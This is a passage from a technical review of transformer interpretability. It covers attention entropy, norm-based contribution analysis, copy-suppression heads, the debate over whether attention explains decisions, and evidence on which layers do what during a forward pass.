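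They then averaged the sensitivity over all heads, without training a classifier, and tested it with five models on five sets of questions. Given one right and one wrong answer, the method ranked the right one higher 73.6% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. The best alternative that also needed no training reached 68.5%, and the model's stated confidence reached 65.5%. A trained probe of the model's activations did about as well, at 73.9%, when applied to a kind of question it wasn't trained on. For Llama-3.1-8B, the uncertainty of the next-token predictions worked better than HeadEntropy.

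This is a useful warning signal but weak evidence for the explanation behind it. A head with 90% of its attention on a sink has a sensitivity of about 0.19 even if it spreads the rest evenly over 100 tokens. The average may therefore partly measure how much attention goes to sinks. A model can also learn a false association well, and the resulting pattern would be just as concentrated.

### Opposite readings of the same number

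Low entropy could mean that a layer has located the relevant evidence, while high entropy could mean that it is combining information from the whole text. Sakai and colleagues tried using both ideas to improve an existing method, DoLa, which compares the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer and favours tokens that have become more probable in between. DoLa normally picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones. Sakai and colleagues instead picked the layer with either the highest or the lowest attention entropy.

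The table shows results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the percentage of probability that the model gives to true answers.

| Model | Ordinary output | DoLa | Highest entropy | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.4 | 56.5 | 55.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 42.7 | 59.0 | 60.4 | 60.7 |
| LLaMA-33B | 47.1 | 57.7 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
| LLaMA-65B | 46.5 | 58.7 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
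| Gemma-7B | 47.5 | 57.7 | 57.6 | 58.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 56.3 |

Both rules beat ordinary output by a wide margin in every model, and they differ by at most 0.6 points except in LLaMA-7B. DoLa does about as well without using attention. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from comparing layers, with little added by the choice between high and low entropy. A comparison with randomly picked layers would show whether entropy helps at all.

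Aizawa and Igaue noticed that in an image model, patches showing an object tended to have low entropy and background patches high entropy, so they discarded high-entropy patches to save computation. When they kept 70% of the patches at each of three stages, accuracy on one dataset was 86.72% with Rényi entropy of order 10, the best of the four orders they tried, and 86.14% with Shannon entropy. With no patches removed, it was 86.74%. On a dataset of aircraft, accuracy fluctuated as they removed more patches, so small differences between the orders mean little.

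To train a model to reason, Li and colleagues ranked the tokens in each response by entropy and trained on only the lowest or highest fifth. Training on low-entropy tokens was stable but fell behind ordinary training on harder problems. With high-entropy tokens, five of eight runs collapsed, but the other three averaged 12.3% on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 5.8% for ordinary training. They got the best results across four tests by using all tokens and gradually shifting the emphasis from low to high entropy, which raised the average score from 34.4 to as much as 37.4.

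## Why attention patterns mislead about what a head does

Attention entropy reduces a pattern to one number, but even the full pattern is weak evidence of a head's function. It shows which positions the head reads from, but not what the head writes. The vector at each of those positions may also contain much more than the identity of the token there.

### Weight and contribution

Position $j$ contributes $a_{i,j}\,f(x_j)$ to a head's output, which is the attention weight times the transformed vector $f(x_j) = x_j\,W_VW_O^h$.

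Suppose one token gets an attention weight of 0.8 and its transformed vector has a length of 0.1, while another gets a weight of 0.2 and its vector has a length of 1. The first contributes 0.08 and the second 0.2, so the second contributes 2.5 times as much despite having a quarter of the first token's weight.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of the whole product, $\lVert a_{i,j}f(x_j)\rVert$, which they call norm-based analysis. They applied it to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's heads attend heavily to the marker that separates passages, but the marker contributed little. Its transformed vector tended to be shortest where its weight was highest, with a rank correlation of −0.69. This supports the idea that attending to the marker is a way for a head to do nothing, as with attention sinks in decoders.

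BERT also discounts common words in a way that its attention patterns don't show. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but a word's frequency had almost no relation to its attention weight (0.06).

Kobayashi and colleagues tested attention weights and contributions in a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they picked the German word with the highest weight or the largest contribution, then compared these picks with reference alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a standard alignment program.

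Attention weights are still a reasonable first guide to how much ordinary words contribute to a head's output. In a typical BERT head, the standard deviation of the transformed vectors' lengths was 22% of their mean, while attention weights can differ by factors of hundreds. For words other than punctuation and special markers, weight and length were almost uncorrelated (−0.06), so one did not generally cancel the other.

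Vector norms can also mislead, because they ignore direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other, and a long vector has no effect if no later component reads its direction. A norm doesn't show whether a head raises or lowers the score of the word it attends to.

### Heads with the same pattern and opposite effects

Reversing the sign of a head's value-output matrix $W_VW_O^h$ would leave its attention pattern, its entropy and all its norms unchanged, but the head would subtract everything it used to add.

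GPT-2 small has heads that come close to this. In the indirect object task, the name movers and the negative name movers both attend to "Mary", but the name movers raise its logit and the negative name movers lower it. Wang and colleagues confirmed this from the weights. They took the vectors of names after the first layer's MLP, multiplied them by each head's value-output matrix and the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. Each name mover passed this test for more than 95% of names, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they repeated the test with the sign reversed, the negative name movers passed for 98% of names, compared with 12% for an average head.

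*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) investigates what one of these negative heads, head 7 in layer 10, does in ordinary text. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just appeared. At "and", the head responds to this prediction by attending back to "love" and lowering its logit, which makes the right word, "war", more probable.

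They first tested this account on the head's weights:

- **What it writes.** They calculated the head's output when it attends to a single token, for every token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most.
- **Where it attends.** They used the direction that predicts a token as the query and compared it with the keys of all tokens. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match was the token itself.

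The head responds to what the model is about to predict, rather than only matching repeated words. Matching repeated words could also have produced the second result, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them. But the match was much weaker when the researchers used the token's embedding, after the first MLP, as the query.

They then tested how much of the head's behaviour this mechanism explains on ordinary web text. At each position, they kept only what the head read from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. Of that, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They compared the resulting predictions with the intact model's, using KL divergence, and did the same after replacing the head's whole direct effect with its mean:

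$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{mechanism only}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}} = 76.9\%$$

Restricting only where the head reads preserved 95.2% of its effect, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%. Most of the unexplained effect is therefore in what the head writes. The account also doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

The name "negative name mover" reflects the task used to study the head more than the head's general function. When McDougall and colleagues gave GPT-2 small repeated sequences of random tokens, which have no grammar or indirect objects, this head suppressed the expected repetition more than any other head did. They found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia models.

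Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair in the indirect object task. After the three name movers were ablated, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the later heads' compensation. The negative heads attended less to "Mary" because it was no longer strongly predicted, while the backup name movers attended to it more. How attention patterns change after an intervention can distinguish heads whose ordinary patterns look alike.

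The reason models learn to suppress copying is less clear. Removing the head's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, so the head may protect the model from confident mistakes. It may also correct crude copying by earlier layers, improving calibration as a side effect.

### What a position contains

After the first layer, the vector at a position can include information from any earlier position. The induction heads in the indirect object task, for example, attend to "went" only to read the information about "John" that an earlier head wrote there.

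In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats "Sally" partly because later heads attend to the name of an aunt or uncle. The word "Sally" alone doesn't indicate an aunt, so earlier heads supply that information. They match first names with the titles before them, so they attend from "Sally" to "Aunt" and record at "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". An attention map of the later heads would highlight "Sally" but not show that "Aunt" mattered.

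MLPs can also change which of the sources mixed into a position has the most influence, even though they process each position separately. Suppose a vector is the sum of (3, 0) from one word and (0, 2) from another. The first word contributes the larger vector, but if the MLP's neurons respond only to the second number, its output depends entirely on the second word.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) extended norm-based analysis to MLPs in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers Through the Lens of Attention Maps* to measure how much MLPs change token-to-token contributions. A non-linear function of a sum can't be split directly into one term per source, so they used integrated gradients, which divide the output among the sources by adding up gradients between a zero input and the real one. They compared the ranking of all token-to-token contributions before and after each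 MLP. On a scale where 0 means no change in the ranking and 1 means no correlation, the average change was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. The MLPs often strengthened links within words and fixed expressions, such as between "soap" and "opera".

The rest of the layer undid much of this change. In most layers, the vector already in the residual stream was more than twice as long as the MLP's output, so the earlier mixture still dominated their sum. Normalisation also shrank the few dimensions that carried most of the MLP's effect on the ranking. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of dimensions that normalisation shrinks most, the average change fell to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2. A map that leaves out the MLPs may therefore be fairly accurate for a whole layer, but less so in the last layers of BERT and the early layers of GPT-2, where the cancellation was weaker.

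An attention pattern can't show whether a head is using the word at a position or something an earlier layer added there. The word can still matter after earlier layers mix in information from other positions, because its embedding remains part of the residual stream. Name movers, for example, copy the name they attend to.

### Is attention an explanation?

The best-known argument about attention patterns began with recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update an internal state. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models in which one recurrent network read the text forwards and another read it backwards. A single attention layer took a weighted average of the resulting vectors, and a classifier used that average to make the decision. They argued that if attention explains a decision, the weights should agree with other measures of each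 word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different decision.

Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.37. Correlations with the effect of deleting each word were similarly modest. These two measures generally agreed better with each other than with attention.

"Attention is not Explanation" tested the second expectation, that different attention weights should give different predictions, in two ways. It shuffled the attention weights, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the model attended mostly to "waste", but moving the attention to "was" gave practically the same prediction. The search often found such alternatives. The main exception was medical records showing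 that a patient had diabetes, where a few words were decisive and moving attention away from them usually changed the output.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, compared removing the highest attention weight with removing a random one. If attention indicates importance, removing the highest should flip many decisions, and removing the random one should flip almost none. They call the results of their single-weight tests a "tentatively positive picture", but in many cases neither removal changed the decision, even in models that attended to ten or fewer sentences.

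Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A film review averages 179 words, and the classifier reduces them to one number, so many different sets of weights can produce the same result. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

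They also tested whether the models needed attention. With equal weights on every word, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another. When a model barely needs attention, alternative weights are little evidence about whether attention explains its predictions. Jain and Wallace had found some of their weakest correlations on the second dataset, 0.08 and 0.13 for its two classes.

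For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions $\hat{y}_b$ while moving its attention $\alpha_a$ away from the original $\alpha_b$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD measures the difference between the predictions, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes the attention patterns apart. Training did produce adversaries, though this was harder than choosing weights for each text. On film reviews, one adversary had an average attention distance of 0.615 from the original, out of a possible 0.69. Its F1 score was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original.

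They then gave the weights to a simpler model that scores each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights identify important words, they should help this model too. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review excerpts | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
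| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than the adversary's on every task except anaemia, where it was hard to train an adversary with very different attention. This shows that the original weights contain information about which words matter. It does not show that the original model's decisions depended on those weights, since the adversary reached nearly the same decisions without them.

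*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) criticises the trained adversary on two grounds. Training the second model to copy the first model's mistakes may push it towards similar attention, making alternatives look rarer than they are. Nobody can tell, either, whether a very different attention pattern is a false explanation or another valid one without knowing which explanations are plausible for the dataset.

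The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter separate plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its decision. They concede that their adversarial models should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation. Locating a computation requires a faithful explanation, so Jain and Wallace's warning still applies there, even though their search exaggerated how freely attention can vary. Kadem and Zheng see this debate as a main reason researchers turned to ablating heads.

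### How much carries over to transformers

These results don't transfer directly to transformers. The recurrent models had one attention layer immediately before the decision, while a transformer has many heads whose outputs feed into later layers. Most of the tests also involved choosing between two classes. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train adversaries that produced different attention patterns for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A language model has to score its whole vocabulary at every position, which may leave even less room for alternative attention patterns.

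Mixed information is probably a problem in transformers too, because every layer after the first receives vectors that already mix information from different words. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent networks with an encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose from about 0.37 to 0.65. They suggest it had been lower because each recurrent state could contain information from the whole text.

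Different attention patterns can also do the same job in a transformer. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) studies two-layer models that generate balanced strings with several types of brackets. It proves that, with a minimal first layer, such a model can predict optimally at any length if and only if its second-layer attention meets a certain balance condition. Some patterns that meet this condition resemble a stack, which a programmer would normally use to track open brackets, but quite different patterns meet it too. The trained models typically did not match the stack-like pattern exactly. The proof doesn't show how often each pattern occurs, because training may favour some solutions over others.

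Kamath and colleagues saw attention shift between heads when they intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", they had to alter the keys of roughly 3% to 10% of its heads, apparently because later heads began attending to the name when earlier ones stopped. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

### Patterns that predict without causing

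An attention pattern may help predict how a model will behave even if it doesn't reveal what the head does. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, using 270 small transformers with one to three layers. The models had to accept or reject strings of brackets, and two rules fitted all the training data. One rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while the other also requires correct nesting. The string "())(" satisfies only the first rule, because it has two brackets of each kind but the third has no opening bracket to match.

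All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on data like the training set. On strings where the two rules give different answers, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few only checked whether the first bracket was an opening one. The researchers tried to predict which rule a model would follow from its attention on data like the training set. They call a position a violation if the string up to that point has more closing brackets than opening ones, and they looked for heads that separated violations from all other positions.

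Models with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule. This was true of two-layer and three-layer models separately, and the attention patterns helped predict which rule a model followed even after accounting for its training settings. One-layer models had no such heads and never learned the nesting rule.

Ablation gave a different picture. The researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens, then tested the models again on the unfamiliar strings. The result depended on how the heads had treated violations:

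- *Violation-detecting heads* always attend more to violations. In models with these heads, ablation made the nesting rule less accurate, as one would expect if the heads help to implement it.
- *Sign-matching heads* attend to violations only if the string ends on one, and otherwise attend to the other positions. In models with these heads, ablation made the nesting rule *more* accurate.

The presence of sign-matching heads indicated that a model had learned the nesting rule, but their attention interfered with applying the rule to unfamiliar strings. Ablating one head at a time and replacing outputs with their mean led to the same conclusion. The heads may be a by-product of learning the rule, or they may work properly only on familiar data. About a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings attended to violations instead on unfamiliar ones.

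The ablations lowered accuracy on familiar data by only 0.6% on average, and their effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested only familiar data could have concluded that attention hardly mattered.

Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch between attention patterns and function in 79 models that turned statements into questions. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a model has to move "does" to the front. The training data fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. Models with a head that reliably attended to the main clause's auxiliary tended to follow the second rule on new sentences. But ablating those heads left the models' behaviour essentially unchanged.

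This is good evidence that patterns can predict behaviour without causing it. But the method needed many trained models and a known set of possible rules, and a researcher with one large model usually has neither. A correlation across models also can't show whether a particular head supports a rule or interferes with it.

### Explaining where a head attends

Kamath and colleagues turn the problem round and explain the attention pattern itself. They use sparse autoencoders to split the residual stream at the two positions into features, which they can often label with a concept. The head's score then splits into one term for each pair of features:

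$$\text{score}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{m,n} p_m\,r_n\,\big(u_m\,W_QW_K^{\top}\,u_n^{\top}\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $p_m$ is the activation of feature $m$ at the reading position, $r_n$ is the activation of feature $n$ at the position being read, and $u_m$ and $u_n$ are the features' directions. The largest terms show which combinations of features increase the head's attention and which reduce it.

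They also calculate what the head does with that attention. For a source feature $s$ and a feature $t$ that it influences in the next layer, with activations $p_s$ and $p_t$, a head's share of the link is

$$a_{i,j}\;p_s\,p_t\,\big(u_s\,W_VW_O^h\,u_t^{\top}\big)$$

This combines the attention weight with what the head writes, so it covers the information that a pattern alone leaves out.

Researchers found two groups of heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that can attend from the colour to "banana" when the model is asked whether a banana is yellow. In *concordance heads*, pairing yellow with banana raises the attention score, and pairing red with banana lowers it. *Discordance heads* do the opposite. Concordance heads write a signal that the property is plausible, while discordance heads write a signal that the statement is discordant. Attention to "banana" can therefore support either "Yes" or "No",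 depending on the head.

To test this explanation, the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads, leaving the prompt unchanged. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped the model check the sum 18 + 5 = 23, where they responded to features for numbers five apart. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first computed 18 + 5 and then compared the result with 23.

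The method explains attention scores better than it explains the final pattern. The softmax can give a position a high weight simply because the other positions have low scores, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. The autoencoders also leave part of the residual stream unexplained. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the method showed that heads attended to the option carrying a "correct answer" feature. It only partly showed how the model had worked out which option was correct, because error terms hid the information from other positions.

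## Which layers do what, and in what order

A transformer shows temporal specialisation if its earlier and later layers do different work during a forward pass. "Time" here means depth within that pass, not the order in which the model learns things.

A single effect that peaks at layer 20 is weak evidence that layers do different jobs in sequence, because the peak may come from how the experiment treats depth. Two effects measured in the same way are more convincing if one fades where the other begins. If a late step uses the result of an early one, damaging the early step should make the late one fail. If the order of two layers matters, swapping them should make the model perform worse.

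### Recalling a fact in three steps

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied when information travels to the end of a prompt, whereas causal tracing is used to find vectors that can restore a fact. In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", "Beats Music" is the subject, "is owned by" expresses the relation, and the correct completion, "Apple", is the attribute. They tested GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model answered correctly.

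Only attention can carry it there, so they blocked attention. If the last position $N$ is not to read from position $c$, the researcher sets that score to minus infinity in every head of a layer:

$$\text{score}_{N,c} = -\infty \quad\Rightarrow\quad a_{N,c} = 0$$

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" blocked attention from the last position in the prompt to either the subject or the relation words. The softmax then shares the lost weight among the remaining positions. The paper blocked attention in windows of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the relation words had the most effect in the earlier layers, where it reduced the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject had the most effect in the middle and upper layers, where it reduced that probability by up to 60%. The subject's information moved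 at the same depth whether the subject opened the prompt or came later.

Blocking the first token hurt the prediction whatever that token was, probably because it serves as an attention sink, so part of the damage was unrelated to facts. When Geva and colleagues left the first token visible, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The two peaks remained, at different depths.

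They then applied the logit lens to the last token of the subject. This technique multiplies a token's vector by the unembedding matrix, as if the vector had come from the final layer, to get a list of likely tokens. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the vector for "Iron Man" gave tokens including "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". For each subject, they counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was 4% for the average of the subject's raw embeddings in GPT-2 XL.

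The early MLPs supply most of this. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLPs at the subject's last token lowered the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. Zeroing ten layers' outputs may give the rest of the network inputs unlike those it saw in training, so the difference between MLPs and attention is more reliable than the 88% figure.

The last step is extraction. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to what each attention layer wrote at the end of the prompt and checked whether the model's eventual answer ranked first. In GPT-2 XL, it did in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, mostly in the upper layers, compared with 31.3% for the MLPs. With the subject blocked, the attention figure fell to 30.2%. At the subject's last token, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the heads were not just forwarding a finished answer.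 For 30.2% of the extractions, some head's value-output matrix already linked a token of the subject to the answer, which complicates the view that facts are stored in middle-layer MLPs.

One experiment tested whether extraction depends on enrichment by giving the later attention layers the subject's vectors from early layers. Extraction became up to 50% less frequent. Using early vectors for the other words reduced extraction less, so those words' vectors seem to be usable at an earlier layer.

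This is good evidence that extraction comes last and needs an enriched subject. The order of the first two steps, enriching the subject and moving the relation to the end of the prompt, is less clear. Neither seems to depend on the other, so they may well happen in parallel. The timings are also approximate, because the blocking windows cover several layers and the logit lens is least reliable in the early layers. The windows are that wide because a blocked position can still receive information that a third position picked up earlier.

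### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, looked for an order that holds for text in general, not just for factual recall. In four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, they deleted each layer in turn, then separately swapped each pair of adjacent layers, and compared the predictions with those of the intact model on a million tokens of text. Swapping tests order more directly because every layer still runs.

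The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy when a layer was deleted or two were swapped, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. The first layer was the exception in every model, and deleting it left predictions close to guesswork. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia but left most of GPT-2's predictions intact. In an earlier deletion test, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also found that only the first layer was crucial.

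From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages.

| Stage | What the layers do | Main signs |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Join nearby tokens into words and names | Heads attend mostly to the last few tokens; deletion is very damaging |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens is still far from the final prediction |
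| Prediction ensembling | Turn that information into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Remove what would blur the prediction | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The promoting neurons appear about halfway through the network and are most common at about 85% of its depth. Lad and colleagues say the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, stages can overlap, and some kinds of token may go through them differently.

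The swapping results are hard to reconcile with a strict layer-by-layer order. If layer 12 needed exactly what layer 11 had just produced, reversing them should break something. The results are compatible with broad stages but hardly test them, because neighbouring layers mostly belong to the same stage. Swapping a layer from the second stage with one from the third would be a better test. The averages may also hide rare computations that do need a fixed order, and self-repair may hide some of the damage.

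*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) names two ways layers could work together. In compositional assembly, each layer builds on the increasingly abstract results of the layer before it. In ensemble averaging, many similar layers make much the same update, and adding more layers mainly averages out their errors. Temporal specialisation requires at least some compositional assembly.

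### What the second half adds

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much each layer matters to the layers after it. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems, skipped one layer, and recorded how each later layer's contribution changed. If layer $l$ normally adds $c_l$ to the residual stream and adds $\bar{c}_l$ after the skip, the change is

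$$\frac{\lVert c_l - \bar{c}_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}$$

They took the largest value over all positions and prompts, so as not to miss layers that are needed only occasionally.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed what later layers computed, while skipping one in the second half changed it little. Layers in both halves mattered about equally for the prediction at the current token. But when they skipped a layer only up to some point in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after it, second-half layers had hardly any effect, apart from a few near the top. They conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half refines the current prediction. The logit lens's predictions begin to agree with the model's final output at about the depth where the second half starts.

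Some of this decline is unavoidable. The last layer's output at one token can't reach later tokens within the network, because no attention layer follows it. But a layer just past the middle still has almost half the network above it, so a sharp drop there needs another explanation. The size of each layer's contribution is weaker evidence. The residual stream grows as layers add to it, so a vector of the same length changes it less in later layers.

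If models work through problems step by step, harder problems should also use later layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues computed the average depth at which layers have their effect:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Here $e_l$ is layer $l$'s effect on later layers or on the output, measured at later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts a model had to chain together to answer a question. The study used only 20 examples per level, so it could have missed a small trend. It also trained linear maps from the layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to those of the deeper 14B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which is consistent with the larger model spreading the same computation over more layers.

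Small models trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps, so the architecture does not force models to use the same depth for every step. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested for adaptive depth use with a relational reasoning task. The best evidence came from the models trained with fewer constraints, which reached plausible predictions earlier on easier problems and used more layers overall to combine information.

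*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) repeated the skipping experiment on models of protein sequences. Skipping early layers usually changed the layers after them more than skipping late layers did. But in ESM3, most layers in the first half had little effect when skipped, and every model that did not generate sequences in order also had a region of early layers with little effect.

### Assembling a word from its pieces

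In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) provide previously missing causal evidence for the detokenisation stage. They took words that are normally a single token in Llama 2 7B and split them in two, for example "po" and "or" for "poor". If the model recombines the pieces, the vector at the second piece should come to resemble the vector for the whole word, so they measured the similarity between the two at layer 30 of 32.

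The experiment uses pairs of words in which one split succeeds and the other fails. For example, "poor" (po-or) succeeds and "error" (err-or) fails. Their second piece is the same, so any difference must come from the first piece through attention. In other pairs, such as "folder" (fo-lder) and "food" (fo-od), the first piece is the same, so attention carries almost the same information in both words. The experiment patched from the successful split into the failed one at the second piece and measured how much of the gap closed.

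| Patched output in layer 1 | Same second piece | Same first piece |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 53% | 1% |
| MLP | Below 28% | 53% |

Layer 1 is the second layer, since the researchers count from zero. In the pairs with the same second piece, patching before layer 1 had no effect. So within layer 1, attention first brings over a signal about the first piece, and the MLP then combines it with the second. Three of the layer's heads together closed 39% of the gap. Patching layer 1 attention closed only 6.2% of the gap for ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

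The process took up the first 6% to 30% of the layers in twelve models. It took one to five layers in models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position. The measure, a similarity between internal vectors, tracks the model's behaviour. In the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's top prediction matched its prediction for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

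### Changes of content and changes of place

Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated their "dog" or "cat" experiment in two larger models. The last position again held the outcome of the test first and the answer word later, though the gap between the two stages varied. The ranges below cover six languages, except in the last column of the first and third rows.

| Model | Layers | Outcome of the test | Answer word from |
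|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 21–22 | 23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 27–28 | 29–35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 23–27 | 30 |

The late layers seem to hold particular answer words rather than a general mechanism for choosing between two answers, even though a clear boundary in depth separates them from the earlier layers. A direction or small subspace trained to switch "dog" and "cat" did so almost perfectly in all three models, but it had practically no effect on a new pair of words. In Gemma-3-4B, it also switched the same pair in other languages.

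In rhyming, the change is in which token position the model uses. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and the model had to end the next line with a rhyme, such as "night". They tested whether the model reads the rhyme from "fright" throughout, or first moves the information to the newline that follows.

Linear probes suggested that large models in all three families tested had prepared the rhyme at the newline, but patching supported this only in Gemma-3-27B. Each patch replaced the vector at "fright" or at the newline with one from a line ending in another sound, and the test counted how often the completion took the other rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patches at the rhyme word worked in the early layers and lost most of their effect around layer 30. Patches at the newline then became effective, and 63%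 of completions took the other rhyme when the patch was at layer 33. In the other models, which included every Qwen3 size up to 32B and every Llama-3 size up to 70B, patches at the newline had almost no effect at any layer.

Five heads in layers 28 and 30 account for most of the handover. Ma and Rui chose them by how much attention they paid from the newline to the rhyme word, then tested them with path patching, which produced the other rhyme in 57% of completions. Patching any single head had no measurable effect. The patching results come from only five pairs of lines, and the 95% interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far larger than this uncertainty. That difference also means that size alone does not produce the handover.

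Order is harder to establish when a model writes out its reasoning, because each token it emits feeds the results of late layers back into the first layer. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, studied this case using Qwen2.5-0.5B on simple maths problems. They recorded each head's output at every token of the written reasoning and inserted it into a run that answered directly, just after "The answer is". No single head moved the output meaningfully towards that of the reasoning run, but a larger set of heads patched together did, so a map of single-head effects is a poor guide to which layers matter here. Random activations did not have this effect. Activations from a different problem had a weaker one, so part of what the heads carry is not specific to the problem.

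### The three-phase entropy profile

Attention entropy also changes with depth. In *Sparse Growing Transformer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) computed the normalised entropy of each head at the last token and averaged it over the heads in each layer. Across several open models, these averages went through three phases from the first layer to the last. Models of different sizes but with the same number of layers and heads also had similar head-by-head patterns. In Qwen3-0.6B, some heads had consistently high or consistently low entropy across 11 tasks.

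The stability of the entropy profile is a reason to doubt that its three phases correspond to three kinds of work. If a phase reflected the recall of facts, for example, it should look different on tasks that need no facts. The profile depends mainly on the number of layers and heads, so it looks more like a property of the architecture, which is how the paper describes it. Attention sinks could also produce part of the profile, since mean entropy should fall wherever many heads start to attend to the first token.

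Masking the high-entropy heads hurt performance most, which is some causal evidence about what the heads do. Chen and colleagues take it to mean that these heads gather evidence from across the text. But most of the low-entropy heads were attending to sinks, and such heads often add very little to the residual stream, so the comparison may be largely between heads that contribute to the output and heads that barely do. It also doesn't establish the order of the phases. That would require masking the heads of one phase at a time and finding that different abilities failed.

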